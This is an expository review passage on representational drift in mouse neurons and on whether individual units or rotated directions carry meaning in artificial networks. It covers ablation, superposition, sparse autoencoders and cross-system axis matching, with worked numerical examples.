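Some apparent drift comes from changes in the animal's behaviour. If a neuron fires faster when a mouse runs, and the mouse runs a little less every week, the neuron's response to an image will shrink even though the neuron itself has not changed. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports similar drift in many areas, including part of the hippocampus where cells did not reliably represent the images. Changes in arousal or running can affect all of these areas at once.

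Driscoll and colleagues had tried to rule this out. They modelled each cell's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of trial and other variables, and found that a model fitted on one day no longer predicted the cell's activity a few weeks later. Population activity also differed more between distant days than between trials on which the mouse behaved very differently. Behaviour is therefore unlikely to explain most of the parietal drift, although a behaviour the researchers didn't measure still could.

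Losing track of a neuron would also look like drift. Schoonover and colleagues found that the shape of a unit's electrical impulses on day 32 had a median correlation of 0.97 with its shape on the first day, compared with 0.31 between different units. Their most convincing check compared familiar and unfamiliar odours in the same units during the same sessions. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted at 0.4 degrees per day, while responses to unfamiliar odours drifted at 0.9 degrees per day. When daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar odours drifted as fast as the others. Mixing up the units would have affected responses to both kinds of odour. The contrast between films and gratings is evidence against tracking errors for the same reason.

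Recordings in 2013 showed that the group of active cells in the mouse hippocampus changed over weeks in the same maze, but some scientists wondered whether changes in smells or sounds were the cause (Live Science, *Memories aren't static in the brain*). In *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, Climer, Davoudi, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this with mice in a virtual reality system that controlled the input to several of their senses. The cells still drifted, and differences in the sensory environment or in behaviour had no detectable effect on how fast they drifted. The best predictor of drift was a cell's excitability, or how readily it fires, with more excitable cells drifting less.

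In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which lies upstream of the hippocampal area CA1, while mice explored familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. This is hard to explain as recording error, and it suggests that at least some drift comes from a region's inputs rather than its own cells.

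### Drift without any change in the connections

Most explanations of drift assume that synapses change, which means downstream areas have to change too. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that changes in neurons' excitability alone could cause drift. They simulated networks in which neurons inhibit one another and jointly track an input. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, so they fire more and their preferred stimuli shift towards the one it used to cover. With the same weights, a downstream area still receives almost the same sum.

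An example with two neurons, A and B, shows why a decoder could fail anyway. Suppose the brain's readout is A + B, and a stimulus produces (4, 0) on Monday and (0, 4) a month later, because A has become less excitable and B now responds instead. The brain's readout is 4 on both days. An experimenter who fits a decoder on Monday has no reason to give B any weight and might choose the weights (1, 0). That decoder's output is 4 on Monday but 0 a month later, because the coding direction has turned by 90 degrees.

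A fitted decoder's decline therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the brain loses. The cos 60° calculation has the same limitation because it assumes that the readout was initially aligned with the code.

In a simulated network of 2,592 neurons, small random changes in excitability produced about as much turnover of active cells as Driscoll had found, and a decline in population correlation similar to that in the piriform cortex. A decoder trained across many simulated days worked nearly as well as the true readout. These matches show only that changes in excitability could cause the drift. Excitable hippocampal cells drift less, which fits the idea but doesn't test it, because that finding concerns how excitable a cell is, not how much its excitability changes.

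Long enough recordings could distinguish the two explanations. In the model, fixed connections limit how far a neuron's preferred angle can move, so the shifts should stay clustered around zero however long the recording lasts. In simulations with noisy synaptic learning, the shifts eventually spread evenly over all angles. Existing data from the motor cortex show a cluster, but slow synaptic drift would also produce one if the recordings ended early enough.

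### When the geometry stays and the neurons change

If downstream areas used only the relations between activity patterns, individual neurons could change freely as long as those relations held. The evidence on whether they hold over time is mixed. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) analysed brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of images over a year. The response to any one image drifted, but the dissimilarities between responses to different images stayed stable. However, each measurement pooled many neurons, and most of the drift was a change in average response, which could have come from falling arousal as people got used to the scanner.

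*Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in mouse visual cortex, nearly half of the neurons active for a stimulus changed between sessions. The tables of similarities between stimuli correlated at only about 0.4 across sessions, but this correlation didn't fall further as the gap between sessions grew. In the piriform cortex, however, the relations between very different odours kept changing.

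*The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* followed mice for 32 days in enclosures of varying shape. Neural activity drifted in directions perpendicular to those that distinguished the contexts, and the drift affected all contexts alike. A readout fitted to one period could therefore still tell the contexts apart weeks later.

*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes earlier findings within single regions as consistent with orthogonal transformations from one session to the next. Orthogonal transformations include both reorderings of the neurons and random rotations, which have very different effects. The brain's apparent rotation of its native axes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that those axes are arbitrary.

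Suppose four neurons each fire at 10 spikes per second in a different quarter of a maze. If they swap places, every neuron still fires in exactly one quarter. A rotation that mixes all four equally would instead give each axis a value of 5 or −5 in every quarter. Both changes leave the distance between the activity patterns for any two quarters at 14.1, so they have to be distinguished by the tuning of individual neurons rather than by geometry. Driscoll's neurons continued to fire at particular places, and in the piriform cortex the sparseness of the responses barely changed over 32 days. Real drift therefore looks much more like a reassignment of roles than a random rotation, although it isn't an exact swap, because cells gain and lose responses separately.

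### A label that expires

Driscoll and colleagues conclude that individual parietal neurons don't have specified roles in the network. Over several weeks, that seems right for most of them. About 7% kept a consistent relationship with the task over intervals of 10 to 20 days, which is too few to support a theory that every cell has a permanent meaning. For most of the maze, the activity of the least consistent neurons was also a better indicator of which way the mouse would have to turn than the activity of the stable ones.

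The single-neuron view doesn't require a neuron's tuning to be permanent, though. The kind of code Barlow proposed can stay equally sparse over a month while the cells that carry it change. The connections matter throughout, because a downstream neuron receives input from particular axons and has to weight them suitably at the time. Drift refutes the idea that a neuron's label stays correct for life, but only in some brain areas and for some stimuli.

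These changes in tuning are at least as much of a problem for a population account that relies on fixed directions, because the weights that define a coding direction also go out of date. The decoders that failed in the parietal and piriform cortex were population readouts.

Some neurons are also more stable than others. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, reanalysed the parietal recordings and the film and grating data. In most cases, the overlap between a neuron's information and that of other neurons predicted its stability better than the strength of its tuning did. They suggest that neurons with more overlap respond to features that matter in many situations, and that their shared connections help to correct them when their tuning drifts. If so, labels stay accurate longest for the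 neurons whose information the rest of the population could most easily replace.

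## 2013 to 2023: single units, random directions and superposition in artificial networks

An artificial network's units keep their tuning once training stops. Researchers can record all of them at once, rotate the activity and ablate any direction. So they can directly compare units with rotated axes, which physiologists have rarely been able to do.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran an early comparison of single units and random directions. For each unit, they picked the images that activated it most from a set the network had not trained on. They did the same for random directions, ranking images by φ(x)·v, where φ(x) is the layer's activity and v is the direction. On handwritten digits, the top images for a unit shared some visible property, such as a diagonal stroke, but so did the top images for a random direction. They found the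 same with photographs in AlexNet, an image classifier. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in the units.

They judged the images by eye, without a score, and looked only at the most extreme responses. They acknowledged that this leaves a direction's behaviour on all other images unexplained.

### Counting concept detectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, such as beds, wheels and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in its top 0.5%. They measured the overlap between these regions and each concept's pixels by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the result was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the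 number of different concepts its units detected.

They applied this to 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. A random rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, even though the rotated layer contained the same information. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also found a significant drop in an AlexNet trained to recognise objects.

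The 2013 and 2017 results can both be right. Suppose one unit responds only to beds, with a peak of 10, and another only to waterfalls, with a peak of 8. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives an axis that peaks at 7.1 for beds and 5.7 for waterfalls. The few images that activate this axis most strongly would all show beds, so a viewer would call it a bed detector. A larger sample of its strong responses would include waterfalls, so its overlap with "bed" would fall.

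The 2013 observation may therefore still be correct, but the conclusion that units are no better than random directions doesn't hold, at least for these networks. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels, only about a fifth of a unit's marked area has to fall on it. Bau and colleagues also kept only the best label for each unit, so a "detector" could respond to several other things. Their test shows that units match named concepts better than random directions do, but not that each unit has one meaning.

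### What a network loses without one unit

A unit can match a concept without contributing much to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablating units in three image classifiers. They measured a unit's class selectivity by comparing its average activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the others, μ_rest:

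selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose average activation is 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. If a network relied mostly on selective units, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

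Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of the damage done by removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorted scenes into 365 classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which is a loss of only 0.14 points when averaged over all 365 classes.

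Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from ablating it, but found that it does predict the damage to the class affected most. They also ablated randomly rotated directions, a control that most single-unit studies lack. Ablating units did more damage to particular classes than ablating rotated directions, both in AlexNet and in a newer network. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, but it does so for both units and rotated directions. Some of the difference could still come from response strength, which varies more among units than among random mixtures of them.

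This is good evidence that the native axes mattered causally in those networks. How much they matter depends on training. Dropout, which silences random units during training so the network can't rely on any one of them, greatly reduced both the damage to single classes and the number of interpretable units.

Ablation can also miss units that matter, because if two units do the same job, removing either one may change little. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point in explaining why ablation studies conflict. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing selective units does more harm early in training than later. But the positive findings have held up reasonably well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found many interpretable units in newer classifiers and in image generators.

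### Storing three features in two dimensions

Many other units could not be understood as detectors of one thing. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit for which the computer-generated image meant to activate it strongly was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), such polysemantic units were a main reason for preferring directions to units.

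Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation and built a toy model to show that it can happen. The input x is a list of features, each of which is usually zero. A matrix W squeezes them into a smaller layer, h = Wx, and the model tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i. Without the ReLU, training amounts to minimising

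Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term falls as the model stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. For a linear model, the overlap always costs at least as much as an extra feature is worth, so it keeps the most important features and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes the balance because it removes negative errors. In an example that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

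w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so each active feature adds −0.5 to the readout of each of the others. With b = 0, the model gives:

| Active features | Stored pattern h | Readout before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

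The model recovers a feature perfectly when only that feature is active. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out and the result is the same as if none were active.

If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error of the shared plane is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average for the third gives an error of p(1 − p). The shared plane has the lower error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05 its error is about 0.004, compared with 0.048. Superposition therefore works better when features are rare enough that two are seldom on at once.

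### Why the unit axes may not hold the features

This model favours no particular axes in the small layer because the next weights can undo any rotation of it, as in a linear network. To create a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the small layer as well, and gave the layer five units for ten features.

When the features were often active, each unit stored one feature and the model did not store the other five. As the features became rarer, the model stored more of them, and units began to store more than one each. At the sparsest settings, each feature used a different pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so every unit took part in four features. The ReLU made it useful to align features with single units, but with only five units, storing extra features helped the model more than limiting each unit to one feature.

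Even then, the axes weren't arbitrary, because each feature used only two of the five units. A random rotation would have spread each feature over all five.

It is less clear how far this applies to real networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that, as the model predicts, polysemantic units in one image classifier are more common in later layers, where features tend to be rarer. But polysemantic units aren't proof of superposition, because, as Shi and colleagues note, rotating perpendicular features away from the unit axes is enough to produce them.

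### How superposition differs from mixed selectivity

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues connect superposition with the mixed selectivity that neuroscientists describe. In both, one unit responds to several things, and a later stage has to combine the responses of multiple units to tell those things apart.

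Mixed selectivity resembles superposition, but one difference is that rotating the activation space can create or remove mixed selectivity, because it is a property of individual units. Rotation doesn't affect superposition, which depends on the angles between feature directions.

Nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex also differs from superposition in the ratio of variables to dimensions. The mixing spread a few task variables over many dimensions, which let a readout separate more combinations of them. Superposition packs many features into few dimensions, which makes readouts worse.

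Superposition relies on most features being absent most of the time. The variables in a laboratory task are usually all present at once. For example, every shape on the screen has a colour. Representing these variables in overlapping directions would therefore cause constant interference.

A recent experiment shows that units can be mixed even when the subspaces for different tasks don't overlap. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for two sets of axes such that ablating either set would damage only one of two tasks. In networks with tanh units, whose response levels off at both ends, the separation score was 0.00 for sets of single units and 0.37 after a rotation. The rotated subspaces were perpendicular. In networks with softplus units, which respond like a smoothed ReLU, single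 units scored 0.59. The rotation had an advantage over single units because it was fitted to separate the tasks, but fitting the assignment of tanh units to the two sets raised their score to only 0.08.

### Sparse autoencoders

A layer that stores more features than it has units cannot give every feature its own axis, even if the axes are rotated. Elhage and colleagues suggested looking for more directions than there are units after training, a problem known as sparse coding. By 2023, several groups were using sparse autoencoders to do this in language models.

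A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activity. It turns a layer's activity h into a longer list of numbers f, called latents, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction, usually fixed at length 1, and each latent is the amount of that direction in h. In the standard version, training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents for any one input. A layer with 1,000 units might have 10,000 latents. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent, label it, and change its value to see whether the network's output changes accordingly.

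The method does not depend on the native axes, because rotating h and then rotating E and D to match gives the same latents and the same loss. It keeps one idea from the single-neuron tradition, Barlow's sparse code, but with learned directions in place of cells.

The method makes strong assumptions about geometry: activity is a sum of features, and each feature has the same direction in every context and varies only in strength. It has to split a ring-shaped feature, such as a remembered location, into many latents. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* also questions whether a direction keeps one meaning at every length, because making a layer's activity larger can switch units in later layers on or off.

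The sparsest description may also differ from how the network stores its features. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 together produce (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An autoencoder with a spare latent could add that direction to its dictionary and describe the pattern with one latent active at 1 instead of two. If the two features often occur together, the penalty favours this, even though the model stores them separately.

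Later results have strengthened these worries. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different features in the same activity, although the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible.

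Klindt and colleagues compared several ways of finding directions in an early layer of an image network. They scored each direction by the similarity of its five top images, using an automatic measure that partly agreed with human judgements. Directions found by k-means clustering scored higher than single units and slightly higher than those from a sparse autoencoder. The advantage over single units largely held in recordings from visual cortex too. These results are compatible with *Network Dissection*, which drew directions at random rather than searching for good ones. Clustering groups images that produce similar activity, which favours it on a test of whether top images look alike.

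Work on the toy model had already suggested an alternative to one fixed dictionary. When features tended to occur together, the model stored them along nearly perpendicular directions, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. An ordinary subspace could then describe the activity for a narrow range of inputs. Elhage and colleagues thought such local descriptions would not be enough for claims about safety, which have to hold for every input. Researchers nevertheless tested local models against sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026.

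### Do separately trained networks find the same axes?

Even if certain units matter in one network, different ones might matter in another. Some earlier work suggested that wide networks converge on similar units. After researchers reordered the units of one trained network to match another's, they could average the networks' weights with little loss of accuracy, and wider networks lost less.

In 2023, Brown and colleagues measured how strongly the activity of matched units correlated across separately trained networks. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the correlation. Wider networks also lost less accuracy when averaged with an untrained network, so their tolerance of noise probably explains much of the earlier result.

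The networks learned different axes, yet retraining couldn't repair a rotated layer. The most likely explanation is that many different bases work well, but a random rotation rarely produces one of them. Two networks whose units match poorly could still store the same features, divided differently among polysemantic units.

Brown and colleagues made the axes agree much better by copying the first two blocks of layers from one network into another, freezing them and training the rest from a new random start. This worked in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. The early layers therefore strongly influence which axes develop in the later ones, even when the task alone does not determine them.

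## From 2022: why some axes recur across brains and vision networks

Brown and colleagues had looked for shared units by comparing trained networks with untrained ones, and found little sign that training produces them. Khosla and colleagues instead rotated one system's axes and checked whether they then matched another system's axes less well. They tested brains as well as networks. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study in 2026.

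### Match, rotate and match again

de Varda and colleagues later applied the same test to language models and describe how it works. Two systems, X and Y, respond to the same stimuli, and the test has five steps:

1. For each unit in Y, find the unit in X whose responses correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively, over part of the stimuli.
2. Measure each pair's correlation over stimuli left out of the first step, and average the results.
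3. Rotate X by a random orthogonal matrix Q, find new partners and measure again.
4. Repeat with partial rotations Q^α, where α rises from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation).
5. Search for the rotation of X that gives the highest score, as an estimate of the ceiling.

The second step is necessary because, with thousands of units to choose from, some will correlate well by luck.

Suppose X and Y contain the same two units, whose responses are uncorrelated and equally variable. The score is then 1. Rotating X by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.71, and rotating X by 22.5 degrees lowers it to 0.92. If Y's units were instead random mixtures of X's, a random rotation of X would not change the score on average.

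Khosla and colleagues ran such tests on several kinds of recordings from different brain systems, and on convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes agreed between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks that process the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of perceptual cortex and convolutional networks come much closer to the ceiling than those of language models.

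The agreement between brains and networks weakens the explanation that people have cells or areas selective for faces, places and food because these things matter to human survival, since networks don't need these things to survive. Human interests still have some influence on the networks, though, because people chose what to photograph and, for classifiers, the labels.

### A match that doesn't favour large networks

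Scoring similarity by each unit's best match makes a large network look similar to almost anything. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two small networks that have nothing in common and a large one that contains copies of all their units. Every unit in either small network has a perfect match in the large one, so both score 1 against it, even though they score 0 against each other.

Their soft matching distance avoids this by requiring every unit to take part equally. They compare it to moving goods between warehouses. Each of the N units in X holds 1/N of the goods, and each of the M units in Y must receive 1/M. Moving goods from unit i to unit j costs the squared distance between their responses, xᵢ and yⱼ, across all the stimuli. The squared distance between the systems is the cost of the cheapest plan:

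d² = min Σ Pᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|²

Here Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from unit i to unit j. If the systems have the same number of units, the optimal plan moves each unit's full amount to a single partner, as in one-to-one matching. A related score uses the plan that maximises the total correlation between units, with each pair weighted by the amount moved between them.

A large network might contain exact copies of a small network's two units, plus two units uncorrelated with either. Each unit in the small network then has half of the total weight to assign, but each unit in the large network can receive only a quarter. Each small-network unit can therefore send a quarter to its copy, but must send the other quarter to an uncorrelated unit. The two copies contribute 0.25 each, so the score is 0.5 instead of 1.

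Khosla and colleagues' test does match each axis with its best partner, but rotating a system doesn't change its number of axes, so that number alone can't explain a fall in the score after rotation.

Khosla and Williams combined soft matching with rotation in two kinds of small convolutional image classifier. As they rotated one network's representation, its agreement with the other network's fell steadily in both early and late layers. This happened whether the networks differed in random starting points, architecture or training images.

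This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' result. If one strong signal dominates a layer, nearly every unit follows it, so units in two networks can correlate well even if their axes are arbitrary. Untrained networks could match closely for this reason. Rotation changes only the axes, not the signal, so it isolates the part of the agreement that depends on the axes.

### Does a stricter measure tell models apart?

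Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had each seen 1,000 images three times. They looked at three high-level visual pathways. Neuroscientists traditionally associate only one of these, the ventral stream, with recognising objects. Linear regression ranked the classifiers and pathways much the same way in every comparison. Soft matching scored the ventral stream above the other two pathways, and convolutional networks above transformers as models of the ventral stream.

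Many neuroscientists would have predicted that, which is encouraging but isn't independent proof that the stricter measure is right. A good model should both distinguish mechanisms and predict one animal's responses from another's, but strict matching may do the first better and the second less well, according to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025).

Geometry may also be more consistent across people than axes are. *Invariant inter subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 19 patients who were recognising images. Of the coding schemes it compared, the pattern of similarities between responses was the most consistent across people. However, the electrodes had 244 contacts in total, about 13 per patient, and were in different places in different people, so matching contacts would be hard to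 find even if the brains contained matching neurons. Axes can also recur more often than rotation would allow and still vary more than the geometry does.

### What a voxel can show about neurons

Some of the evidence on brains comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so a voxel that responds only to faces doesn't have to contain neurons that respond only to faces.

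Suppose a voxel contains equal numbers of two kinds of neuron, whose responses are a + b and a − b. Their average is a, so the voxel appears to respond only to a, although every neuron in it also responds to b. If instead half the neurons respond only to a and half only to b, the average is (a + b)/2, and the voxel appears to contain neurons that respond to both.

Voxel axes that recur across people show that their brains group neurons in similar ways. If neurons with different tuning were scattered at random, each voxel would average over so many of them that all voxels would respond almost alike. The grouping is a real feature of the native layout that a measure of geometry would miss. But evidence about single neurons still has to come from recording them individually.

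### Recurrence without classes

In the mouse survey by Posani and colleagues, neurons formed clusters only in a few primary sensory areas. Axes can still recur across brains without such clusters, because recurrence only requires the same kinds of tuning to appear in each brain, with or without sharp boundaries between them.

Suppose two brains each have 180 orientation-tuned cells, with preferred angles spread evenly over 180 degrees. The cells don't form discrete classes, yet every cell in one brain has a partner in the other whose preferred angle is within half a degree. Mixtures of cells with different preferences have no such partner, so rotating the neural axes would make the matching worse.

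Rotation would make no difference if each brain's tuning came from a Gaussian cloud centred on zero, so the fall in agreement that Khosla and colleagues found after rotation is evidence against that kind of continuum in the sensory systems they tested. We can infer little from this about the areas where Posani and colleagues found no clusters, because most of those areas are further from the senses and the mice were making decisions.

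Axes can also recur across brains even if the responses of individual neurons drift over time. A matching test pairs units by their responses at the time of the test, so two brains could keep the same set of roles while the neurons that fill them change.

### Saving energy

Several theories could explain why a system would favour some axes. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) started from the facts that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. They proved that, for independent variables encoded linearly, the code that uses the least energy gives each neuron only one variable.

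In the simplest case, two neurons encode two variables, a and b, each either 1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common. A neuron that encodes only a needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from going below zero, so it fires at a + 1. The mixed neurons below are a 45-degree rotation of this code. They need a higher baseline, √2, because a and b can lower the same neuron's rate at the same time. Energy use is the sum of the squared rates.

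| a, b | Pure: a + 1, b + 1 | Cost | Mixed: (a + b)/√2 + √2, (a − b)/√2 + √2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 8 | 2.83, 1.41 | 10 |
| 1, −1 | 2, 0 | 4 | 1.41, 2.83 | 10 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 4 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |

The pure code uses an average energy of 4, and the mixed code uses 6. Any rotation between the two also uses more energy than the pure code. The readout weights rotate with the code, so their total squared size stays the same and can't make up the difference.

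The result depends on which combinations of values occur. If only one variable is active at a time, the four cases are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pure neurons still need a baseline of 1, but the mixed neurons now need only 0.71. Squared activity, summed over the neurons, averages 3 for the pure code and 2 for the mixed one. The variables are uncorrelated in both examples, so a lack of correlation isn't enough to favour pure neurons.

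Dorrell and colleagues (2024) worked out the general condition for linear codes. It depends mostly on whether the variables cover their combined range, including the corners where both are extreme. They used this condition to suggest why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which is important for navigation, mixed place with reward in one experiment but coded them separately in another.

The theory offers a reason why axes exist and why they recur. The corners are a property of the environment, so two animals that encounter the same combinations of variables should develop the same axes, apart from the order of the neurons. Khosla and colleagues found benefits consistent with this account, including fewer active neurons and shorter wiring to later stages, but these benefits don't show how the axes arose.

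The theory seems to predict more specialised neurons than were found in the mouse task. Every combination of image side and block type occurred, so the theory's simple case favours separate neurons for each variable, but most brain areas showed no such classes of neurons. Mice presumably encode much more than the variables in the experiment, and nonlinear mixing makes it easier to follow flexible rules. Saving energy is therefore probably one of several pressures on how neurons encode information, and a weaker one outside sensory areas.

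### Moving the special directions

An operation applied unit by unit can also favour the unit axes. The best test is to apply the operation along other axes and see whether the activity aligns with them instead, as *The Spotlight Resonance Method* did.

The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. In one, the compressed layer had 24 units, and the activation function applied tanh along 48 directions that were not the unit axes. The method sweeps a cone around the plane containing two of these directions and measures the share of activity patterns inside the cone at each angle. In this example, the cone extended about 26 degrees to either side of its center line.

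After training, but not before, the count rose and fell in step with the new directions. When the special directions were moved off the unit axes, the activity did not cluster around the unit axes at all. The compressed layer had no activation function immediately before it, so the function could not have arranged the activity patterns directly. Training must have adjusted the earlier weights to arrange them this way.

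Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, went further and removed the special directions altogether. Ordinary tanh squashes each unit separately, while the alternative squashes only the length of the whole pattern:

f(x) = tanh(|x|) · x/|x|

For the pattern (3, 0), both functions give about (1, 0). For (3, 4), ordinary tanh gives about (1, 1), which points in a different direction from the input, while the alternative gives about (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction. In autoencoders with ordinary tanh, activity tended to form separate clumps, whereas with the alternative it stayed continuous. In preliminary results, clumping was associated with slightly worse reconstruction, so an axis that the design favours isn't necessarily good for the task.

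These experiments show convincingly that an activation function can create preferred axes. They used small networks and left out other possible causes, such as normalisation and optimisers that treat each weight separately.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether sharing axes helps ordinary image classifiers. They trained 180 networks, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network in a chosen layer and others for avoiding them. The matching networks classified images more accurately in every layer tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But soft matching depends on geometry as well as axes, so the networks trained to avoid the reference may have lost useful geometry too. Training networks to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two effects.

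Preferred axes also appear where no activation function acts directly. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used image networks to predict one person's brain responses. They kept only the units with the largest regression weights, refitted the regression and measured how well these few units predicted the responses. They repeated this with random rotations and with principal components, which concentrate as much variance as possible in a few axes.

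In some vision transformers, the native units did as well as the principal components, although the layers' outputs had no nonlinearity. A nonlinearity at the output therefore isn't required, though nonlinearities elsewhere in each block could still contribute indirectly. Robinson and Bonner suspect the effect comes from optimisers that keep a separate record for each weight. The training task also mattered, as the same architecture had more specialised units after learning from captions or without labels than after learning to classify images.

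### Hard tasks and kinks that don't go away

Neither energy nor an activation function fully explains why two networks would develop the same axes. In the Spotlight experiments, activity gathers around directions that the designer chose, but a network could still assign those directions to features in many ways. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a hard task rules out most of these assignments, because fewer networks can solve it.

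They distinguish weak from strong alignment between networks. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one network's activity into the other's for every input in the task. The map must keep different activity patterns distinct. The networks are strongly aligned if the activity of each unit in one network matches that of a unit in the other, up to a rescaling. In both definitions, a unit's activity is its input to the nonlinearity.

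By the theorem, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment of the "used" axes in the earlier layer. With a ReLU, an axis is used if the unit's input crosses zero during the task and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight.

Two units are enough to show why. Suppose network A's units receive inputs z₁ and z₂, and network B's receive (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The networks are weakly aligned before the ReLU, because B is just a rotation of A. Now hold z₂ at 1 and raise z₁ from −1 to 1:

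| z₁ | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The output of A's first unit is flat up to a kink at z₁ = 0, then rises. Both of B's units change at a constant rate throughout. A weighted sum of two straight lines is also a straight line, so no linear map can produce A's kink from B's activity. If the next layer of A uses that unit, the two networks can't be weakly aligned there.

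A layer may also have units that the task doesn't need. If d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of used axes with which any network of that design could do as well on the task, then

share of axes that match ≥ m/d

A task that needs 60 used axes in a layer of 100 units therefore guarantees that at least 60% of them match, compared with only 6% in a layer of 1,000 units.

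The strongest conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- Both networks have similar layered designs and apply a ReLU, or its smooth relative softplus, to each unit separately.
- They are weakly aligned at both layers, for every input in the task.
- They are minimal, in the sense that they have few or no units whose nonlinearity the task doesn't need.
- With softplus, the counted units also can't be duplicates or opposites of one another, or cancel out in certain other ways.

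Yamins and Nayebi prove that small departures from weak alignment still leave many axes approximately matched. They also prove that, for minimal solutions to a hard enough task, linear agreement at the last layer extends to all earlier layers. They conclude that brains and networks probably had to converge, and that the choice of measure for comparing them matters little.

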